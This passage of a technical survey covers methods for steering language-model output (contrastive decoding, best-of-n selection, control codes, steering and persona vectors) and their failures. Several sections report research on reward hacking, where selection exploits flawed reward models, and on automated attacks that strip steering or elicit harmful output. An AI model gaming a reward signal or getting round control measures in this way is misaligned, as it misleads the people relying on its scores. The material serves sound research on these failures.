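DetoxiGen uses a soft prompt to build an anti-expert with fewer trained parameters. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, trained 100 vectors on toxic comments alone, so that GPT-2 wrote toxic text when the vectors preceded its input. At each token, they ran the model without the vectors to get a probability P and with them to get P_toxic. They then replaced P with P + α(P − P_toxic), set negative results to zero and rescaled so the probabilities summed to 1. With α = 5, a token with P = 0.10 and P_toxic = 0.15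 drops to zero, while a token with P = 0.10 and P_toxic = 0.08 rises to 0.20 before rescaling.

With GPT-2 Large, 11.5 per cent of prompts led to a toxic continuation, at a perplexity of 27.5. Both figures are slightly better than those for DExperts, and the developer stores only 100 vectors instead of two extra models. Generating each token still takes two runs of the model. In a smaller test, raising α from 1 to 5 reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 17.2 to 11.5 per cent. Raising it to 9 brought no clear further reduction and increased perplexity further. *UniDetox* (2025) uses a similar contrast with a toxic model to generate text for detoxifying language models.

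PREADD needs no training at all. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, ran the same model with and without an extra piece of text, *r*, at the start of its prompt. They then changed each token's log-probability to

log p(x_t | x_<t) + α[log p(x_t | r, x_<t) − log p(x_t | x_<t)]

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary prompting, a larger value strengthens the prompt's effect, and a negative value reverses it. Suppose "idiot" has a probability of 0.02 normally and 0.10 after a sentence announcing offensive text. With α = −1, its probability falls to 0.004 before rescaling, while the probability of "and", which the sentence hardly affects, stays about the same.

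PREADD gave better control than a plain instruction. On highly toxic prompts, the average toxicity of text from OPT-6.7B, a base model, was 0.375. Telling the model to avoid toxic text raised this to 0.441, whereas PREADD lowered it to 0.299. A FUDGE discriminator, which needed labelled data, lowered it to 0.355. When the model had to continue positive film reviews negatively, ordinary prompting succeeded 31 per cent of the time, FUDGE 53 per cent and PREADD, with α = 2, 63 per cent. PREADD's advantage over prompting may be smaller with an instruction-tuned model.

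PREADD can also use examples of unwanted text, because a negative α subtracts their effect. In one version, Pei and colleagues used as the extra text whichever of 1,000 toxic sentences was most similar to the prompt. This lowered toxicity from 0.152 to 0.122 on randomly chosen prompts, slightly further than the general description of offensive text did, but the description worked better on the most toxic prompts.

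The text tended to break down when the adjustable strength, α, went above about 2.5 or below about −2.5, mostly in tasks that steered towards an attribute, because nonsensical tokens could become much more probable.

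## How do discriminators fail?

Selecting texts by a discriminator's score concentrates its mistakes in the output. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's texts are good, and the discriminator passes 90 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 texts, 90 good ones and 45 bad ones pass, so a third of what passes is bad. If only 1 per cent of the texts are good, 9 good ones and about 50 bad ones pass, so about 85 per cent of what passes is bad. The same discriminator is therefore much less reliable for an attribute that the model rarely produces.

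### Why stronger selection can make texts worse

In best-of-n selection, drawing more texts makes it more likely that at least one is good, but also that at least one fools the discriminator. Suppose again that 10 per cent of texts are good, and that one text in 1,000 is bad but has some feature that earns it the highest score. Good texts score above all the other bad ones.

| Texts drawn | Chance that the selected text is good (%) |
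|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 65 |
| 44 | 95 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 37 |

An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this flaw, since it affects only one text in 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Researchers call it over-optimisation or reward hacking when true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

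Selecting more strictly on a score that overstates quality doesn't always make the selected texts worse. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error follow bell curves with the same variance. Texts that score two points above average are then, on average, one point above average in true quality. Stricter selection still improves quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score.

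When a discriminator selects the highest-scoring text from a very large number of drafts, the quality of that text depends on how often the discriminator makes large errors. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this, assuming that quality has an upper limit and that errors are independent of quality. If the errors follow a bell curve, quality keeps improving as the number of drafts grows. If they follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common, quality levels off. If very large errors are more common still, quality eventually returns to that of a randomly chosen text, because an extreme score then reflects almost nothing but an extreme error. Selection can even do worse than chance if the errors vary most among bad texts, since most of the highest scores then go to those texts.

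### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then selected replies with a small model and scored them with the large one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gain in true score closely followed

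d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The gain is greatest at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. In reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to score well, penalizing KL divergence had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. Because the judge was also a model, these results don't show how far selection departs from what people want.

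Huang, Block and colleagues avoided this problem in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) by using questions with known answers. The table shows how much selection changed the school mathematics accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, as a percentage of its original accuracy. The last column is for a more cautious method they propose.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Cautious selection |
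|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Generating thousands of answers and picking the one with the highest reward model score gave worse results than generating a single answer when the weakest reward model was used, but much better results with the strongest.

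Gui and colleagues found that such failures were uncommon when selection was moderately strong. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, choosing among up to 32 replies. The top-scoring eighth of replies was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing computer code. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs was highest when choosing between two replies and 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing among 32. With three other reward models, any selection made the results worse. One of these, Nemotron-340B, has 340 billion parameters, so large reward models can fail too.

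These tests may understate the risk for attributes such as politeness, which no program can check. They also use at most 32 replies, and a flaw in the top thousandth of scores would seldom affect the result until there were hundreds of replies.

### Limiting the strength of selection

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer texts. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to find the best number of texts for each combination they judged to be at risk, and the other half to check that number. Compared with always choosing among 32 texts, this raised the share of correct answers by 0.85 percentage points on average, and by 9.2 points in the six combinations where the top scores were misleading.

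Another remedy is soft selection, which picks each text with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If three texts score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 and λ is 5, their probabilities are 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01. The top-scoring text is not always picked, so one inflated score has less effect. In Gui and colleagues' tests, a version based on the ranks of the scores did about as well as limiting the number of replies.

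Khalaf and colleagues tested soft selection on 60,000 replies to one prompt, using a score that was accurate except among the highest-scoring replies, where a higher score meant lower quality. When this reversal affected the top 5 per cent of replies, soft selection with a well-chosen λ gave about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n with about 50 or more drafts. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best selection strength, but it needs true scores for a sample of texts. For an attribute such as tone, people or a stronger model would have to provide those scores.

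HedgeTune searches for a single peak because Khalaf and colleagues argue that true quality can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger. Gui and colleagues' analysis allows more changes if the relation between score and quality itself changes direction several times, so a developer should check a range of strengths before relying on one peak. Soft selection may also help less in other settings. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, describes it as a modest remedy and found no single λ that was best on both measures for every kind of error.

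The cautious method in the table above limits how much a high score can raise a text's probability. Exponential weighting can give a high-scoring text an enormous weight. Huang and colleagues instead make the weight proportional to how far the score exceeds a threshold, and give texts below the threshold no weight. They proved that, once there are enough drafts, adding more can't push quality below a guaranteed level. The method prevented the loss seen with the weakest reward model, but its other differences from best-of-n in the table are within the margin of error.

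Methods that guard against reward hacking can also be too cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that Huang and colleagues' method rejects replies that are better but slightly unusual, and reports that its own method kept improving as the number of drafts grew. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a simple variant of best-of-n eliminates reward hacking, but acknowledges that the variant may be too conservative in practice.

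More labelled data allows stronger selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory says that the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. K should therefore grow in line with log M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

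If the gain were proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 per cent. This formula fitted the experimental results well, with up to 8,192 drafts per prompt, but for the smallest reward model it could not be distinguished from growth proportional to log M. Either way, each further improvement takes many times more data.

### Harm to minority dialects and groups

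Some discriminator errors mainly affect particular groups of people. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, including PPLM and GeDi. They measured how well the altered models predicted harmless tweets in African-American English, matching tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and tweets containing words for minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

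PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned English tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. Without control, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. As Xu and colleagues strengthened GeDi's control, this ratio rose to almost 400. When human raters compared the models' continuations of tweets, they preferred GeDi's to ordinary GPT-2's for staying on topic half as often when the tweet was in African-American English as when it was in White-Aligned English.

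Xu and colleagues trace the harm to the labelled data. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Abusive comments also often target minorities, so words for these groups appear more often in toxic text. If such a word appears in 5 per cent of toxic comments and 1 per cent of harmless ones, a classifier can learn that the word alone multiplies the odds of toxicity by five. Guided decoding then steers the model away from the word, even in a friendly sentence.

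Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar harm when they used a classifier to remove toxic documents from a model's training data. Before filtering, the model predicted text about male and female actors equally well. Afterwards it was worse at both, and the decline was larger for women. Among ethnic groups, the decline was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted better than text about European Americans.

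The classifier also became less reliable as control improved. After strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the texts with high toxicity scores to be harmless. This happens because most flagged texts are mistakes when few texts are truly toxic, as the opening calculation showed. After the strictest filtering of the training data, 30 per cent of the texts rated as probably toxic by Perspective API, a widely used classifier, contained the word "gay". Lowering such a model's toxicity score further could therefore mean removing harmless mentions of gay people.

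Average measures can hide this harm. Welbl and colleagues proved that a filter that accepts at least a fraction ε of texts, each n tokens long, raises the average loss per token by at most −(ln ε)/n. A filter that accepts a quarter of 100-token texts therefore raises it by at most 0.014, even if it rejects every text about women.

It is unclear how far later classifiers have reduced these harms. Xu and colleagues recommended better labelling and training methods that account for biased data, but considered the methods available in 2021 far from perfect. A newer classifier could have high overall accuracy and still cause the same harms. If harmless texts in one dialect make up 1 per cent of the test data, a classifier that flags all of them loses only one percentage point of accuracy, so developers have to measure errors separately for each dialect and group.

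### Failures during guided decoding

Guided decoding adds another source of error because the discriminator must score unfinished text. Krause and colleagues found that GeDi's scores became useless in long texts, where every candidate token got a score close to 0 or 1. Suppose each of the first 100 tokens is 1.1 times as probable under the positive control code as under the negative one. The odds that the text is positive are then about 13,800 to 1. If the next token is only a tenth as probable under the positive code as under the negative one, the odds fall to about 1,380 to 1, but the score stays above 0.999.

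This is why GeDi averages its evidence over the length of the text. In the example, averaging gives the unsuitable token a score of 0.518 and a neutral one 0.524. GeDi raises the scores to a high power to amplify this small difference, but even with the default exponent of 30, the unsuitable token loses only 28 per cent of its weight relative to the neutral one. Krause and colleagues also removed some of the lowest-scoring tokens.

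Text that stops abruptly can also mislead a classifier. Many toxicity tests cut the output after 20 tokens, sometimes in the middle of a word. Welbl and colleagues found that the remaining part of the word could look like a swear word, and that 20 tokens sometimes gave too little context to judge toxicity. Human and automatic ratings tended to agree more on longer passages.

Raising the strength can compensate for weak scores, but it moves the output away from p(x | a). Suppose a model uses two openings equally often, and 90 per cent of reviews with the first turn out positive, against 30 per cent with the second. The first opening then begins 75 per cent of the model's positive reviews. Cubing the scores raises that share to 96 per cent. With exact scores, the plain rule already makes every finished review positive, so the extra strength reduces variety without adding control.

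Strong steering can also make a model assign low probability to ordinary language. Xu and colleagues found that the model's perplexity on real tweets was nearly infinite at GeDi's default strength, so they used a steering exponent of 0.3 for their main comparison.

Some methods reduce fluency much more than others. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards positive sentiment, perplexity rose from 29 to 46 with DExperts, 58 with GeDi and 142 with PPLM. They also measured variety by counting the distinct three-word sequences in 25 continuations of each prompt, relative to length. In the toxicity test, this measure fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when they used only an anti-expert, but it hardly changed with the full DExperts method. This measure captures only wording, so 25 texts expressing the same opinion in different words would still score as varied.

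### What reweighting cannot add

A discriminator can only reweight what the base model proposes. DExperts, for example, discards the base model's least probable tokens before applying the experts, which keeps the text fluent but prevents the experts from restoring those tokens. Best-of-n selection can only choose a text with the desired attribute if the model has written one. If the model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, the chance that 8,192 attempts will include one is less than 1 per cent, even if the discriminator recognises correct proofs perfectly.

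Huang and colleagues show that an imperfect reward model makes this problem worse. If a share p of the model's replies are good, there are cases in which any method relying on the reward model falls short of always giving a good reply by at least

¼ · ε/√p

where ε is the reward model's typical error. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1. The shortfall is then at least 0.125 if one reply in 25 is good, and at least 0.25 if one in 100 is. More drafts can't remove it, because the scores don't contain enough information to identify the good replies.

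Scoring every token can achieve more than choosing among finished texts. FUDGE produced rhyming lines in iambic pentameter, which GPT-2 alone never did in the same test. But GPT-2 already proposed suitable words, and FUDGE's classifiers supplied the knowledge of rhyme and metre. A discriminator that can recognise a valid proof only once it is complete can't guide the model while it is writing one.

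### Circular evaluation

Evaluation is circular when the classifier that evaluates the output also steered it, or is closely related to the one that did. In the opening example, a third of the texts that passed were bad. If the same discriminator evaluates them, it passes them all again, and the measured success rate is 100 per cent. A different classifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes would pass about 62 per cent, close to the true success rate of 67 per cent. The more mistakes the two classifiers share, the more the evaluation overstates success.

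Evaluating text with a separate classifier doesn't guarantee an independent test. Liu and colleagues trained the sentiment experts in DExperts on SST-5, a set of film reviews, and measured success with a classifier trained on the same set. This could favour DExperts over GeDi, whose discriminator was trained on other film reviews. But retraining GeDi on SST-5 made it slightly worse, so shared data probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two methods' results.

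Welbl and colleagues deliberately used different toxicity classifiers to filter outputs and to score them. Both classifiers learned from people's ratings of online comments, so they could still share the annotators' mistakes about dialects and minorities. Human ratings are a better check, especially of the texts the steering classifier scored most favourably, though raters can make the same mistakes.

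### Costs, and the advantage of a separate discriminator

Each new attribute needs its own labelled data, though a few hundred examples of each kind can be enough, as DExperts showed for toxicity. For sentiment, Liu and colleagues used about 4,000 positive and 4,000 negative reviews. An unusual attribute, such as a company's preferred tone, may have no existing dataset.

Steering also slows generation, and PPLM slows it the most. GeDi's extra time depends on the size of the discriminator, so it matters less when the generator is much larger. Best-of-n takes roughly n times as much computation as generating one text, though the n texts can be generated in parallel.

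Guided decoding also needs access to the generator's token probabilities, or at least the highest ones. If a service returns only text, a customer can still choose among finished replies but can't reweight tokens.

Despite these drawbacks, developers can test, replace and adjust a discriminator without changing the generator. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, replacing the weakest reward model with the strongest turned a 5.6 per cent loss of accuracy into a 13.1 per cent gain with the same language model. A developer who finds that a toxicity classifier penalises a dialect can retrain the classifier alone, or lower its strength in the meantime. Correcting the same bias in the language model's weights would require further training of the whole model.

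Testing a discriminator on its own can reveal many problems. In Gui and colleagues' experiments, its ordinary accuracy at ranking replies predicted harmful selection almost as well as a test that looked only at the highest scores. But the risk also depended on which language model wrote the replies, so a developer who replaces that model needs to test the discriminator again with the new one.

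## What do control codes and steering vectors add?

Control codes and steering vectors change what happens inside the model, whereas a discriminator scores the model's text from outside. Control codes are labels that developers attach to texts during training so the model learns what kind of text follows each one. Developers add steering vectors to the activations of a model that has already been trained. Codes require control over training, but using one afterwards takes a single token. The simplest vectors need only a few dozen example texts and no gradient descent, but the developer must be able to change the model's activations at every request.

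### Labels in the training text

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text, starting every training sequence with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. The training was otherwise ordinary next-token prediction, so the model learned p(x | c), the distribution of texts *x* given the code *c*. A user samples from that distribution by typing the code.

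When the prompt was "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene if the code was for a horror-story forum and a satisfied customer's comments if the code was Reviews. With a rating added to the Reviews code, it wrote praise for a hair product at 5.0 and a complaint about a flimsy case at 1.0. Some training texts began with their web address, so users could also invent new addresses as codes. For an address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush and Blair when the address contained 2007, and about Trump and May when it contained 2018. Keskar and colleagues showed samples of this control but did not report how often it worked.

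In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why a code can do more than an ordinary prompt. If the training text mixes Wikipedia and Reddit, an ordinary model has to infer the source from the context, just as it infers a task from examples. Suppose the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of Wikipedia, and the context then contains three sentences that are each four times as probable on Reddit. The odds become 9 to 64, and the model continues in the style of Reddit. A model that receives the source as a code doesn't have to infer it, so in principle the same three sentences can't change the style.

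### Good and bad sentences

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used codes for quality instead of source. A toxicity classifier scored every sentence in the training data, and the researchers put a "good" token before sentences that passed a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of this text, then started each generation with the "good" token. Its outputs averaged a toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

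Labels before each sentence worked much better than one label per document, perhaps because a single token at the start loses influence as the text grows. The model also kept its general ability, since it still learned from the toxic sentences. Discarding bad documents was a strong alternative, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on the two other tasks, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for Python code. However, the model trained on labelled code was worse at solving programming problems than an ordinary one.

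Models did better when the labels were there from the start of training. The score for leaked personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout, compared with 0.0018 when they appeared only in the second half. The fully labelled model was also harder to attack. An automated search for harmful prompts took ten rounds to do as much damage to it as it did in one round to a model with late labels. The labels only slowed the attack, though, and the damage was still increasing after ten rounds.

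### How labels fail

The first problem, which Castillo and colleagues call pre-committing, is that the developer has to choose the attributes before training. If the developer of the good/bad model later wants to control formality, they have to add new labels to the training data and pretrain the model again.

Fine-tuning can add control codes to a pretrained model, but a single token may be too small to encode a complicated preference. In *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Helps Language Model Alignment*, Xue, Wang and Ji (2023) first trained codes for good and bad answers as soft prompts (learned vectors), then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model together with them. On summaries, they compared this model with one fine-tuned on plain phrases such as "A good summary is" instead. Its win rate was 78 percentage points below its loss rate with one vector per code, but 7 points above with 100.

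Control codes also reproduce features of their source that the user didn't request. The Reviews code produces the layout of a shopping site as well as opinions, so it suits a product page better than an essay on a novel. When Keskar and colleagues combined translation with the code for a diet forum, the output stayed on one subject over several lines, as forum posts do. The translation code alone produced unrelated sentences because its training data consisted of shuffled single lines.

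Bayes' rule gives a way to measure such associations. The probability of a source c given a text x is p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c), which ranks sources by how probable they make the text, weighted by the prior p(c). For "Global warming is a lie." the top source was a forum for unpopular opinions. Without the full stop, it was a forum for simple explanations, so the codes had also picked up associations with punctuation.

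The model also learns the labelling errors. Suppose a dialect makes up 10 per cent of harmless sentences, and the classifier wrongly labels half of the dialect's harmless sentences "bad" but makes no other mistakes. The dialect is then about 5 per cent of the harmless sentences labelled "good", and a model that learns the label perfectly will write it about half as often as it should. Such errors can't show up in Korbak and colleagues' results, because the same classifier labelled the training data and scored the output. Correcting them also takes more work than replacing a faulty discriminator, because the developer has to relabel the data and retrain the model.

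### Labels since 2025

Recent work uses labels to make pretraining more efficient as well as to choose a style. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) adds information such as web addresses during pretraining, and the same labels can later steer the model. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested generation without the labels. In experiments with artificial grammars, the benefit of training with labels depended on how much the prompt revealed about the hidden properties of the text.

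*Safety Pretraining* (2025) scatters a warning token through unsafe passages in the training data, which lets the model itself act as a discriminator between safe and unsafe text. During generation, a search procedure avoids continuations that make the token probable. *Introspective X Training* (2026) replaces the labels "good" and "bad" with five grades, or with a written critique that explains the grade. *MOSAIC* (2026) trains fewer than ten vectors for each safety category and leaves the model frozen, so the categories don't have to be chosen before pretraining. Its developers still had to deal with interference between categories and refusals of harmless requests.

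Castillo and colleagues tried to avoid pre-committing by labelling almost everything. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. They grouped 7,208 features from a Google model into 844 units and labelled every passage of about 256 tokens with units that were active in it and some that weren't. Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, receives these labels through a separate encoder, which the text can't alter. They also made the training texts by splicing together different passages, so that the earlier text was less useful for predicting what came next and the model had to rely on the labels.

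The main gain was resistance to contrary instructions. When an automated attacker added text to each request to cancel the steering, Mancelle-3B kept 92 per cent of its score for expressing the chosen concept. Two 3-billion-parameter models steered by prompts, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, kept 26 and 19 per cent. Those models had much more training, so Pythia-2.8B is a fairer comparison. After fine-tuning to follow steering prompts, it expressed concepts more strongly than Mancelle-3B when nobody attacked it, and it kept 85 per cent of its score under the same attack. When the attack used trained soft prompts instead, Pythia-2.8B kept at most 42 per cent and Mancelle-3B kept at least 81 per cent. An attacker who could write vectors directly into Mancelle-3B's layers removed most of the steering.

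Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as pretraining. To reduce this, they labelled a smaller dataset and repeated it nearly ten times, which they blame for slightly lower benchmark scores than Pythia's. The 844 units also don't describe every concept well. When the researchers matched a one-sentence description of a new concept to the units, the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.03 to one fitted on examples, where 1 means identical. A trained correction raised this to 0.41.

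### Building a steering vector

A developer can make a steering vector for a new attribute after pretraining, in four steps:

1. Run the model on texts that have the attribute and texts that don't, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Average the activations of each group.
3. Subtract the second average from the first, and scale the difference to a length of 1.
4. During generation, multiply this vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at that layer, for every token.

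This example uses two coordinates, though real activations have thousands. Suppose two formal texts have activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two informal ones have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and their difference is (3, 4). Dividing the difference by its length, 5, gives the steering vector (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose a new token has the activation (2, 1). Its dot product with the steering vector measures how formal it is: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The formal texts have values of 6.4 and 9.2. Steering with a strength of 5 moves the token to (5, 5), whose value of 7.0 is within the formal range. A strength of 10 moves it to (8, 9), whose value of 12.0 is higher than either formal text's. Later layers receive activations unlike those they learned to process, which probably explains why strong steering makes text incoherent. A negative strength makes the text less formal.

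Adding the vector shifts the model's prior, as in the equation for steering and examples, but the vector includes every average difference between the two groups. If the formal texts are also longer, steering will also push the model towards longer text. Similarly, cheerful examples that all mention dogs can teach a model to write about dogs.

### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison of steering vectors with prompting and fine-tuning. It tested 500 concepts on two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which gives low scores more weight than an ordinary average does. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero.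 For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of averages | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
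| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

LoReFT and ReFT-r1 also change activations, but they learn the change by gradient descent. Prompting clearly did best on the larger model, and the simple difference of averages came far behind. A direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily control it. The difference of averages ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94 per cent of the time. A linear probe, which is a classifier trained on the activations, detected concepts equally well but steered even worse, with an average score of 0.098.

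The training data may have weakened the difference of averages. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and the Gemma models wrote those without it, so the vector also captured differences between the models' writing. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed this problem in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* by having one model write both answers to each instruction, but the difference of averages was still weak.

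*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the choice of concepts in *AxBench*, many of which are very narrow because they come from sparse autoencoder features. Prompting's lead over simple vectors has nevertheless persisted. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on Gemma-2-9B and got 1.079, almost the same score as the original.

Trained vectors have improved much more. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally at every token. They therefore trained a gate that sets the strength from the token's own activation **a**:

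new activation = **a** + α · max(0, **a**·**w** + b) · **z**

Here **z** is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and training sets **z**, **w** and b. If **w** is (1, 0) and b is −3, a token with activation (2, 1) is not steered, and one with activation (5, 1) is steered with strength 2α. Heyman and Vandeputte trained such gates to imitate the effect of successful prompts. On *AxBench*, A-PSR, the version that acts at every layer, compared favourably with prompting.

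A small trained component called a shift adapter also came close to fine-tuning in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), scoring 0.867 on the *AxBench* concepts compared with 0.914 for LoRA. These scores come from shorter answers and different instructions, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders and reports that their features can beat simple baselines.

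Yang and colleagues then tested 23 methods on the two Gemma models for more side effects, measuring knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse as well as fluency. No method that steers activations expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without doing more damage overall. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on 50 concepts, as changes on scales from 0 to 2. The last column is for requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, after training in English.

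| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

Answers produced with A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than those produced by prompting, but they lost more than four times as much relevance to the question. Someone who needs a concept to be unmistakable might accept that loss. The overall ranking weights eleven side effects equally, so a user who cares about only two of them could reasonably choose a lower-ranked method.

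### Character traits

Persona vectors apply the same construction to a model's character. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method of Chen and colleagues (2025), which starts from a plain description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. An automated procedure prompts the model to show the trait and to suppress it, then takes the difference between the average activations in the two cases, so the developer no longer has to collect examples by hand.

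Subtracting the vector during generation suppresses the trait, which can help when fine-tuning has changed a model's character in ways the developer didn't intend. The vector can also be used to monitor the trait, since its dot product with the activations shows how strongly the trait is present, as it did for formality in the example. The high detection scores in *AxBench* suggest that monitoring may be the more dependable use. Later researchers combined vectors for several traits, using two opposite vectors for each of the five dimensions of a standard personality model.

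Persona vectors haven't made prompts unnecessary. Heyman and Vandeputte list Chen and colleagues' work among the studies in which activation steering struggled to outperform prompting. However, Heyman and Vandeputte's own gated vectors compared favourably with prompts, including on personas.

### Where steering vectors fail

Steering too strongly damages the text. In *AxBench*, answers followed the instruction less well as the strength increased, whichever method Wu and colleagues used. At the earlier layers, even the concept faded beyond a certain strength. A developer therefore has to search for the best strength, which can differ between concepts.

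The choice of layer also matters. Adding the difference of averages at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B instead of layer 20 halved its score. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* notes that vectors usually work best about halfway through the model. Later layers can also undo a change. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe's direction had no lasting effect on Llama-3.1-8B when they added it at one layer, but worked when they added it at seven layers. A difference of averages worked at a single layer.

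Some models hardly respond to steering vectors. On Pythia-2.8B, Castillo and colleagues found that a vector computed as a difference of averages approached Mancelle-3B's control only at strengths that ruined the quality of the text. So a vector's success on one model is weak evidence that the same method will work on another.

Steering towards one attribute can also change related ones. Bigelow and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and asked it after each sentence how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Steering towards one emotion tended to affect another more when the two were closer in a map built from the model's ordinary ratings (a correlation of 0.65). Steering with differences of averages affected other emotions less than steering with probe directions,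 but its greatest effect on the intended emotion was also smaller.

The two-dimensional example shows how spillover can arise. If long words correspond to the direction (1, 0), steering by 5 along the formality vector (0.6, 0.8) also moves the text 3 units towards long words. An attribute at right angles to formality, in the direction (0.8, −0.6), wouldn't change. A developer could remove the overlap by steering only along the part of the formality vector at right angles to long words, but long words may be part of what makes a text formal. Sadness and anger may also be connected, since stories often contain both. Bigelow and colleagues measured how the model rated stories it read, so spillover in text it writes could be larger or smaller.

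## Which method controls best when all are tested alike?

Developers usually test a control method on their own prompts, with their own classifier and base model, so published success rates aren't comparable across methods. Michela Lorandi and Anya Belz reran twelve systems under shared conditions in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. On sentiment, three learned systems and one prompted model scored within two points of each other. On topic, the two best learned systems scored far higher than the prompted models. But some of these scores give little information about the methods.

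### Twelve systems on the same prompts

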